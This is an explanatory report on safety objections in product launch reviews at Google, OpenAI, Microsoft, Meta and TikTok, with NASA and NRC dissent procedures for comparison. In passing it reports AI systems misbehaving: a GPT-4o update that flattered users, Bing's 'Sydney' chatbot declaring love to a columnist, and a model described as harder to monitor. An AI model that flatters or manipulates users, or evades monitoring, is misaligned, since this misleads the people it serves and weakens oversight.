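# Safety objections before product launches at large technology companies, and what happens to the reviewers who leave

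## What a launch review is and how disputes over it become known

A launch review is the set of internal checks that a product must go through before a company releases it to users. The reviewers decide whether the product is safe enough to release in its current form on the planned date. They can approve the launch, approve it with conditions (such as an extra filter or a smaller first audience), delay it for fixes or tests, or refuse it.

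Delay and refusal are hard to tell apart, because a delay with no end date is a refusal in practice and the company chooses which word to use. In 2018 Google announced that it would "hold off" on offering a general-purpose facial recognition service to developers until it had worked through the technology and policy questions. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) described the 2018 decision as one "not to release" such a product.

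Several groups take part in a launch review. The product team builds the product and usually wants to release it on time, and engineers fix the problems found in the review. A red team attacks the product before release to find how it fails. Trust and safety teams, which set and enforce a company's rules against abuse and harm on its products, judge how users might misuse the product or be harmed by it. Lawyers check that it complies with the law, and executives decide what the other groups cannot resolve. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone whose job includes judging the safety of a launch, whatever their team is called. A single launch can involve many reviewers. *Launching streamlined intent process* (Stenback, 2023) lists six separate gates for a new feature in Google's Chrome browser, of which only privacy and security plainly concern harm to users.

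### An ordinary launch at Google

Google has published accounts of several of its reviews. They cover different products, and some are old or undated, so the steps described below are a composite, and any single product may not have gone through all of them. The example is an imaginary app that turns a typed request into a short video and that teenagers may use.

The team first opens a launch entry, a page in an internal tracking tool, and attaches a design document. The team then fills in a questionnaire and the system automatically assigns a security reviewer, according to *Chrome Security Reviews*, Chromium's instructions for people who work on the Chrome browser. Questions on such forms tend to be plain. For example, *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, Google's chapter on keeping services running through a launch, lists "Could a user potentially abuse your service?" and gives a limit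 on the number of requests the service will accept as the remedy.

That chapter concerns crashes and overload rather than harm to people, but it also describes how deadlines affect a review. Google defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and it has sometimes performed up to 70 a week. Engineers in a hurry tend to sidestep a process they find burdensome, so the company tried hard to keep the checklist short. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. Later, each question was ideally supposed to trace back to a past launch disaster. Google had turned the checklist into a self-service tool by 2017, according to *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017).

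The safeguards the team must build depend on the product and its users. Under the rules in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), our video app would need a robust way of marking its output as AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark. It might also need parental supervision, because minors can use it. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) explains that reviewers assess the underlying model and the finished app separately because their risks can differ.

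The next step is testing. Evaluations mostly check for known risks, while the red team also looks for unidentified ones, a distinction Google (2025) made in a filing with the OECD. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026).

Chromium's *Chrome OS security review HOWTO*, an older guide for Google's laptop operating system, gives the most detailed picture of the exchange between product teams and reviewers. The product team sets a flag on the launch entry to "Review-Requested". The reviewer reads the design document and, if something is missing or worrying, changes the flag to "Needs-Info"; the team answers and changes it back. The flag therefore shows who has to act next. Reviewers aim to respond, though not necessarily finish, within seven days. They normally read the design and not the code, because nobody has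 time to read thousands of lines in every six-week cycle. Google asks product teams to let the reviewer set the flag to "Yes". The reviewer also records what the review covered and how it reached its conclusions. Meanwhile, the managers in charge hold status meetings at which they can move many of the unready features to a later release, according to Chromium's *The ChromeOS security review process*.

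The last step before release is sign-off, the recorded approval a launch needs to proceed. Google's *Getting Approval*, a set of instructions for employees who want to publish code for anyone to use, describes a launch entry with a separate field for each approver. The employee may release the code only after full approval. For AI products, executives with expertise in the subject weigh the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch.

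Even then the app would not reach everyone at once. Google describes releasing first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of users, with countries and languages added in phases. This is generally called iterative deployment, which means releasing a product in steps and correcting faults as use reveals them. It is a sensible precaution, but it also lets a product team answer almost any objection by saying that the company can launch small and fix the problem later.

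### Advice and decision rights

A decision right is the authority to stop or allow a launch, not just advise on it. Suppose the red team finds that 4 in 100 test requests get a video showing a method of self-harm past the app's filter. The head of trust and safety reports this in a memo and asks for three weeks to repair the filter. At one company, the release tool blocks publication until that person approves, so the app doesn't launch. At another, the vice president in charge of the product reads the same memo carefully, decides that a warning screen is enough for now, and launches the app without waiting for the repair.

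Only the first company gave its reviewer the power to stop a launch. The vice president may still be right, because waiting has drawbacks and somebody has to weigh them.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise approving a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision. Under an older Google procedure, described in an undated summary titled *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers themselves decided whether the company should pursue an AI application, and a council of senior executives took over only if several products might be affected.

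Google's later wording is less clear about whether reviewers advise on releases or decide them. In 2025 the company wrote that the decisions of a safety council at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, "inform releases", which could describe an advisory role. In 2026 it wrote that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which suggests that the forum has the right to decide.

A reviewer's formal power to block a launch can also be weaker in practice. The Chrome OS reviewers control the security flag, but under the guide, they should respond to an impasse by bringing in the relevant leads and finding a way forward, rather than "just mark" the launch as a "No". This is escalation, which means taking an objection to someone with more authority than the team that rejected it. Here it turns a veto into a negotiation among more senior people. In the procedure for publishing code,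 the manager of the person who wants to release a project decides whether it is okay to release, and Google encourages that manager to approve unless there is a good reason not to. When assessing any sign-off, it therefore helps to know who can withhold it and who can grant it despite that person's objection.

### What a safety framework and a system card add

A checklist works when reviewers know roughly what a product does, but developers learn much of what a new AI model can do only by testing it. AI companies have therefore added safety frameworks, which are published rules for what safeguards a model needs before release, depending on its capabilities.

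OpenAI describes a way in which a model could contribute to severe harm, sets a capability threshold at which the danger becomes meaningful, tests each model against it, and ties safeguards to the result. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the duty to have safeguards begins during development.

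Writing the standard down in advance is attractive because the company does not yet have a particular product and launch date to defend. But the word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, and leadership makes that judgement. OpenAI also sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A dispute over how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager falls well below that threshold, so reviewers have to settle it under other rules.

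Laws have also begun to shape launch reviews. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets a California statute on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasoning, which gives a reviewer who disagrees a specific text to object to.

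A system card is the safety report that an AI company publishes with a model. It lets outsiders compare the test results with the framework, and it can contain unwelcome news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied the system card for GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The overview does not identify who inside the company argued for or against the release, so outsiders depend on other sources for that information.

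### Disagreement, dissent and whistleblowing

Most arguments in a launch review are ordinary technical disagreements. Two engineers disagree about whether a filter works, and someone settles it by rerunning the test. The flag that moves between "Needs-Info" and "Review-Requested" is designed for these disagreements and takes no courage to use.

Internal dissent begins when a reviewer believes the company is about to release something it should not, and tells colleagues or superiors so against their wishes or after they have decided. The reviewer does not take the objection outside the company. Some employers have invited such dissent, at least formally. Google once encouraged employees at any level to apply for a review of a planned product under its AI principles.

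Whistleblowing is disclosure to an outside body, such as a regulator or a legislature. A concern can reach that point in stages. An engineer might doubt a test result, object to the vice president when the launch goes ahead anyway, and months later send the test logs to a regulator. The stages are worth distinguishing because the employee's risk and legal position change from one to the next. Retaliation, for example, means punishing an employee for raising a concern that the law or company policy protects, so whether a punishment counts as retaliation depends partly on what the employee said and to whom.

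### How outsiders learn of a dispute

Court records and company admissions are the best evidence, but court records vary widely in strength. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. An internal email filed as an exhibit is much stronger because it shows what somebody wrote and when, though not whether the writer was right about the danger. Testimony under oath falls somewhere between the two. When a dismissed reviewer sues, the central question is often whether the company's stated reason was a pretext that hid the real one. Until a court rules on that, outsiders have only the two sides' accounts and some documents to go on.

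A company's admissions are credible because it has little reason to invent facts against itself, but they tend to be narrow. In its 2021 update, Google acknowledged that it had changed its research review process "after a prominent researcher left". This establishes the order of events but not why the researcher left.

In a 2018 case, Google confirmed much less than had been reported. Business Insider relayed reports that Google executives had bypassed standard procedure on Project Dragonfly, a censored search product for China, and excluded important legal and security staff from the deliberations. A Google spokesperson confirmed to the outlet only that Dragonfly had not gone through the company's newly announced review process. Because that process was new, the confirmation does not show that anyone broke a rule, and the other claims remain serious allegations.

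Named testimony, whether in an interview, in a resignation letter or before a legislature, comes next. The speakers put their reputations at stake, and former colleagues can publicly contradict a false account. But reviewers see only part of a decision, and a lawsuit or a new employer may influence what they say. They are most reliable about what they wrote, heard and did, and least reliable about why the executives chose as they did.

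Anonymous reports are the weakest grade of evidence, but they are still useful because people who work at a company often can speak only anonymously. Outsiders cannot check these sources' motives, so readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of them. It helps a good deal if the outlet has seen documents or if the company's reply addresses the specific claim. Without either, an anonymous report is best treated as a lead to check further.

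All of these sources tend to miss objections and disputes that are settled quietly, and careful reading cannot remove this bias. When a product team accepts an objection, the result is a comment on a launch entry and a better product, and no reporter hears of it. A departing reviewer may also settle on confidential terms or sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. If reviewers at one company raise 200 serious objections in a year and product teams meet 190 of them, the rate of overruling is 5 percent. If a newspaper then reports two of the other ten, its readers see only cases in which the reviewer was overruled.

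Things may also be worse than they look. Reviewers who expect to lose may never write down their objections, and they are then missing from both the 200 and the newspapers. Companies also publicize flattering cases when they announce that they withheld a product, as Google did with facial recognition. The public cases can therefore show how a launch dispute unfolds and where a review can break down, but their number doesn't show how often reviews fail.

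## Setting the launch date and the time for testing

A company usually picks a launch date before it knows how the product will do in testing. This is reasonable, because the launch event has to be booked in advance and engineers tend to work faster with a deadline. But reviewers can test the final version only once the engineers have finished it, and engineers often finish late. If the launch date doesn't move, reviewers have less time to test.

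The review still happens, but it covers less, and if a fault turns up near the end, nobody has time to fix it and test the fix.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. The fullest account of the weeks before the release is a July 2024 Washington Post article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous people familiar with the events told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet it. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the three people objected that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing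 if it was safe to launch".

The party is weak evidence, because companies plan parties for launches they expect to go ahead, and even the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the newspaper that he realized in April that time would be tight and took the problem to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results. He maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded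 that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

So OpenAI fixed the date and left open which version it would release. This arrangement is better than the party story suggests, because a reviewer who found something bad could propose an alternative that still met the date. But it works only if the bad result appears within the week and the advisory group has time to understand it.

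OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had tested extensively, internally and externally, to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, and that it would allow more time in future. According to the launch announcement quoted by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI released text and image inputs and text outputs first and delayed the audio features for weeks or months of further work, including on safety.

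GPT-4o did pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported low risk in three of the framework's four categories and a borderline medium score in the fourth, persuasion. Because the testing was hurried, outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the model was safe enough or the testers ran out of time to show otherwise. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI has since stopped assessing models for persuasion before release. As a result, nobody can compare later models with GPT-4o in the category where it scored the highest risk.

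Two lawsuits have since attributed the hurry to competition with Google. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged in 2025 that chief executive Sam Altman moved up the deadline, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a mother whose daughter also died by suicide alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on May 14, ordered a launch for the day before, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

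These are allegations, and Carrier's lawyers cite no source next to the claims about the original plan and the overruling. They also quote a tester who called the cut in testing "reckless", as though the tester meant GPT-4o. The quotation comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes it to someone testing models at that later time.

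The short test week is also hard to connect to the harm. The Preparedness tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not conversations with a person in despair. Carrier herself says that ChatGPT answered her daughter appropriately throughout 2024 and became dangerous after later updates. Eight weeks of testing in the spring of 2024 could not have covered those updates. OpenAI also told the court in the Raine case that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

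### From months to days

The Financial Times article covered more than one launch. In it, eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, described having "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

Two of the criticisms concerned what OpenAI tested. One was that the company ran tests on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that engineers are still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, The Decoder reported. The other concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further, for example on biology, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had published a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed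 out that when the company revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped an earlier promise to do such tests, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the descriptions of reduced testing were unfair. OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results for o3, a reasoning model released that month, and placed it below the "High" threshold in every category.

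The answer about automation deserves serious consideration, and the calculation below gives it some support. The answer about checkpoints depends on a fact that only OpenAI can check.

Google drew a different complaint in late March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises the company made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said on April 2 that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Google did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Later in April, it published a model card, a short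 form of the report, which an AI governance expert called "meager", according to Fortune.

Google may well have finished every test before the launch, even though it published the report late. But the promises that Nolan and Kahn quote cover the content of the reports and set no deadline, so a company can keep them and still publish after millions of people have started using the model, too late to influence the decision to launch. OpenAI similarly released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its system card. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

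The pace has increased since then. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a 2026 memo that the company was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", as quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter post from that July. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, because Chen was describing his own company to people who could contradict him. But he was referring to the time between releases, which a company can shorten without cutting testing time if it tests models while training them. Test windows have probably kept shrinking in 2026, but Chen's remark does not show how long they are.

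### What a week of testing can show

A simple calculation helps in judging whether a week of testing is too short. Suppose a product fails in a fixed share *p* of its uses, and reviewers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If they see none, this value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate a clean run of *n* tests would happen less than one time in twenty.

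A team might run 300 tests a day on a product that is used 100 million times a day, and every test might pass.

| Test window | Tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that bound | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 600 | 0.5% | 500,000 | 6% |
| One week | 2,100 | 0.14% | 143,000 | 19% |
| Eight weeks | 16,800 | 0.018% | 18,000 | 81% |

The fourth column shows how many daily failures the team can't rule out after a test with no failures. The true number could be zero. The last column may be more useful to a reviewer who has to argue for more testing time. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would cause 10,000 failures a day, and a week of testing would probably miss it.

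The formula depends on the number of tests, not on how long testing lasts. A company that runs 300,000 automated tests a day completes 2.1 million in a week, and the bound falls to about 143 failures a day. This is the best argument for OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, and it would nearly settle the matter if the assumptions held.

These assumptions rarely hold. The first is that the tests are independent, but automated tests are often rewordings of a limited set of scenarios. If 2.1 million tests come from 1,000 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the team has effectively run only 1,000 tests. Its bound is then 0.3%, worse than what 2,100 independent tests would give.

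The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise a failure. OpenAI got this wrong in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI explained that its evaluations before release had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. People tend to like flattery, so OpenAI was counting something close to the fault itself as a success. It also conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test of one question and one answer can't detect a problem that builds up over months of conversation.

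Red teams violate the same assumption in the other direction, because they pick the hardest cases they can think of. If they find no failures, that is stronger evidence about the attacks they tried than the formula implies, but almost no evidence about attacks they didn't think of.

The last assumption is that the product stays the same. Suppose the testers find a failure on the fifth day and the engineers repair it overnight. The repaired version is a new, untested product, and the team has two days left to test it, which puts it in the top row of the table. A one-week window therefore gives a week of evidence only if the testers find nothing.

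The calculation hardly applies to the dangers in a safety framework. For those, reviewers want to know the most a model can do when a skilled person pushes it, which depends on how long and how cleverly they push. The Financial Times quoted a person involved in testing GPT-4, whom Carrier's lawyers also cite, as saying that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described its evaluation of o3 as relatively short and expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch article. TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, the earlier model, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR also could not confidently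 put an upper limit on the capabilities of an early version of o1. Its experience therefore supports the complaint that outside testers get little time, but not the claim that they were getting less than before.

### Three ways to set the date

A fixed launch date is the simplest choice. It lets partners and sales staff plan, and it ends a review that could otherwise continue indefinitely, since a careful reviewer can always think of one more test. It makes most sense when the product resembles earlier ones and the company has a tested fallback, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

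A company can instead make the launch date depend on test results. It writes down beforehand which tests the product must pass, and launches once the product passes them. Nobody then has to argue two days before a launch event about what counts as good enough, and a bad result delays the launch by default, as has happened with some products. The drawbacks are that nobody can plan around the date, a rival may launch first, and some of the pressure shifts to whoever writes the tests. A milder version is to fix only the length of the testing period, giving testers, say, three weeks from the day they receive the final version. If the engineers are late, the launch is delayed and the testers still get their full three weeks.

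The third choice is staged release, or iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the main argument for it: laboratory tests and theory can't predict everything, so developers have to learn from real use. If only 1 percent of the 100 million daily uses go to the new version, a 1-in-10,000 fault causes 100 failures a day instead of 10,000, and the developer still learns from real use. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. This is true, and whether the risk is acceptable depends on how bad a single failure would be and whether the company can withdraw the product.

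A company can't take back an open-weight model, because anyone can download the files and keep them. Before releasing one called gpt-oss, OpenAI had outside experts review its worst-case tests, which took several weeks. A company that releases a product in stages also has to delay the right features. OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's audio, but the conversations in Carrier's complaint were in writing.

A reviewer can often tell that a testing period is too short before it ends. The schedule may have no days for repairs, or nobody may be able to name a result that would delay the launch. The version in testing may not be the one the company will ship. The people judging the results may hear in advance that they will need to read them quickly, as the Safety Advisory Group did in 2024. The most useful sign is probably the rate at which testers are finding new kinds of failure. If they found five new kinds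 on Monday and five more on Friday, they have no reason to think they have found nearly all of them.

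## Taking an objection above or outside the product team

If a product team refuses a reviewer's request for, say, three more weeks of testing, the reviewer can accept the refusal or escalate. Accepting is often sensible, because the team may know something the reviewer doesn't. A reviewer who escalates usually goes to someone more senior in the company and, if that fails, to someone outside it.

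The table lists the people who might hear the objection. Companies differ and a reviewer can skip steps, so it is only a rough guide.

| Who hears the objection | What they can order | What they are likely to know | What the reviewer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Usually nothing about the launch, but can press the product team's managers | The reviewer's tests in detail | Little, unless the manager also wants the launch |
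| Review council | A delay or a repair if it has the decision right, otherwise nothing | A summary of the test results | A reputation for being difficult |
| Senior executive | A delay, a smaller launch or more testers | The business case well, the fault from a short memo | The goodwill of the product team and of any manager the reviewer bypassed |
| Board | An investigation, a new policy or a new chief executive | Mostly what executives report to it | The executives' trust, and perhaps the job |
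| Regulator or legislature | Documents and testimony; a regulator may also be able to sue or fine | Little, until somebody supplies evidence | The job and a dispute over confidential material, though some laws protect such reports |
| Press | Nothing | What its sources provide and the company confirms | The same, usually with weaker legal protection |

People further down the table generally know less about the product. A line manager may have watched the tests fail, while a board member or a senator's aide starts with no knowledge of the product. A reviewer who might escalate should therefore write the objection so that an outsider could understand it from the first draft, and include the test, the result, and the change that would resolve the objection.

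### Executives and review councils

Escalating an objection inside a company can get results quickly. OpenAI's preparedness team took its worry about GPT-4o's short testing period to the company's leaders. It didn't get a later launch date, but according to its representative, it did get a tested fallback version, which was a small concession for the executives. A reviewer who can't get a delay can often ask for something similar.

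A review council can help only if someone brings the launch to it. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly bypassed this board and tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. The claim comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

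OpenAI reportedly knew about the plan beforehand and advised Microsoft against the test. The users didn't know which model was answering them. The Bing chatbot drew wider attention only in February 2023, after a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft did not initially disclose the Indian test, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. The claim that the test had bypassed the safety board emerged later still.

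If this account is right, the joint board had the formal right to decide on releases, but Microsoft ran the search engine and could release the model without asking the board. A company can prevent this by setting its release tool to block any launch that lacks the board's approval. Where two companies share a board, the one that doesn't control the release also needs a way to find out when a launch has happened.

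### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did red-team work, tried most of the steps in the table within about four months. In November 2023, he began testing Copilot Designer, Microsoft's AI image generator. He reported what he found to the company's Office of Responsible AI and to the executives in charge of the product, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Jones told CNBC that Microsoft did not address his concerns and later asked him to take down an open letter about them.

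In February 2024, he met US Senate staff. On March 6, he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further.

Jones was most worried about harmful images that users had not asked for. When he typed only "car accident", for example, the tool sometimes added a sexually objectified woman to the picture. He also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe, including for children, despite knowing its risks, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee*. He had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least change its age rating on smartphones, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He asked the board for an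 independent investigation.

The account of what happened inside Microsoft comes mostly from Jones, but outsiders could check his claims about the product because he gave the exact words he had typed, and CNBC reproduced his results. He also offered the company a cheap alternative, a new age rating that would have kept the product on sale. Both choices are worth copying. The FTC's reply shows how little a reviewer may hear from a regulator, which can take years to build a case and usually says nothing in the meantime.

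### Meta's researchers in the Senate

Jones had test results to show, but several researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleged that the company had stopped them from collecting or keeping theirs. On September 8, 2025, six whistleblowers publicly accused Meta of suppressing research into harm to young people, in its virtual reality division and elsewhere, and in some cases of making staff delete it, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

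Two former Meta researchers testified before a Senate subcommittee the next day. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, who had worked at the company for more than six years, said his research on virtual reality had revealed emotional and psychological damage, particularly to women whom other users had sexually solicited or molested. He said Meta responded by demanding that he stop gathering such data. Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025) reports that he continued the work despite threats to his job.

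The other witness, Cayce Savage, had led research on the safety of young people in virtual reality. She told the senators that Meta knew many children were using the product. In her view, Meta avoided acknowledging this because removing them would lower the number of active users it reported to shareholders (Savage, 2025, *Statement of Cayce Savage*).

Meta spokesperson Dani Lever told The Washington Post that the allegation rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about people under 13. In written answers to the committee, Savage denied that the narrative was either predetermined or false (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025), and Sattizahn called Meta's responses to the newspaper "dishonest, at best" (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

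The two sides' claims are more compatible than they sound. Meta could have stopped particular studies, as Sattizahn described, without having a blanket ban. But a few stopped studies don't show how the company treated safety research in general. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) credits five other current and former Meta researchers who joined the disclosure, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as one person's grievance.

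The following week, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Meta to ask how many of its users were under 13, how it reviewed research proposals, and whether its parental controls worked. The question about research proposals was probably the best one, because an answer with documents would show who had stopped which study and why. But senators can't order a company to fix a product unless Congress passes a law.

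### How TikTok's internal warnings reached the public

A lawsuit can also make an internal objection public, even if the employee who raised it never takes it outside the company. North Carolina's attorney general sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that it had designed its app to be highly addictive to minors and had deceived parents about the risks. In August 2025, the court unsealed a video from the state's evidence. RNZ (2025) reported that the video showed current and former employees raising concerns internally that TikTok's algorithm could hurt young users' mental health. TikTok had repeatedly said in public that it believed the platform was safe for young people.

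TikTok had faced a similar disclosure in October 2024, when the US broadcaster NPR reported on sealed material from a lawsuit by Kentucky. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, criticised NPR for publishing the material, which he said "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and relied on outdated documents (Michigan Public, 2024).

This is a reasonable complaint about almost any lawsuit, because the suing side chooses what to quote. Reading the surrounding documents would address it, and to get them, two senators gave TikTok two weeks to hand over everything confidential it had provided to Kentucky.

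Any written objection may end up in court years later, so reviewers should write only what they could defend there and record what they don't know. That possibility also gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage written objections. A reviewer whose manager suggests discussing a problem by phone may want to send a short note afterwards.

### Formal dissent at NASA and the US nuclear regulator

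Some organisations oblige managers to answer an objection. NASA strengthened its system after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew. The accident's investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health, who oversee projects in parallel with the project managers. NASA (2023) says it appoints and funds them separately from the projects to keep them independent.

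An employee who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough to raise with higher management can file a Formal Dissent through one of these authorities. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains the steps to engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The two sides first agree on what the dispute is. Each then sets out the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them, and management decides. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

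NASA promises a "timely" review, but the Goddard engineers gave no deadline. The Technical Authority must make sure someone documents the outcome. Under an earlier version of the procedure, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the dissenter received the written decision, which became part of the project's record.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a more elaborate system. Employees can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft that is still under review. If the agency has already adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion" instead. For these opinions, NRC (2023) lays down the following steps:

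1. The employee describes the agency's position, the alternative, and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't adopt it. The employee also rates the safety significance as high, medium or low, and can name people to serve on a review panel.
2. A programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One comes from the employee's list if there is one. None should have authority over the employee, and people who helped form the disputed position should stay off it where possible.
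4. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then has 75 business days from its appointment to report, and it should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
5. A senior official, usually the head of the responsible office, decides and gives the employee written reasons. The panel's report does not bind this official.

The process was supposed to take 135 business days. An employee could then appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners, and the appeal was supposed to take another 77. The NRC keeps the case file and can publish it if the employee asks.

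Even if everyone met these targets, a dispute with an appeal would last 212 business days, or about ten months. By comparison, OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o evaluations into one week. A software company could ship several versions of a product before such a panel reported on the first.

In March 2026, the NRC cut its target times to 11 to 21 business days for differing professional opinions and 11 to 15 for non-concurrences, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had previously taken 59. Staff now rank each dispute by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on it full time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, had recommended faster answers and effort proportionate to the risk.

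Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the agency had been slow to resolve disputes and that many of them were "not all that safety significant". He said the reviews would be just as thorough. The agency finished two trials in an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, and two cases can't show what happens when the technical question is hard. In its 2023 rules, the NRC had warned against a "schedule-driven process" that failed to recognise how serious or complex an issue was. Panels once had 75 business days to produce a report, so they will now have to do less work or use more people.

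### Little used, and sometimes feared

NRC staff use these procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. This could mean that colleagues settle nearly everything by talking, or that people are afraid to file. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number of filings doesn't measure how well the system works, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

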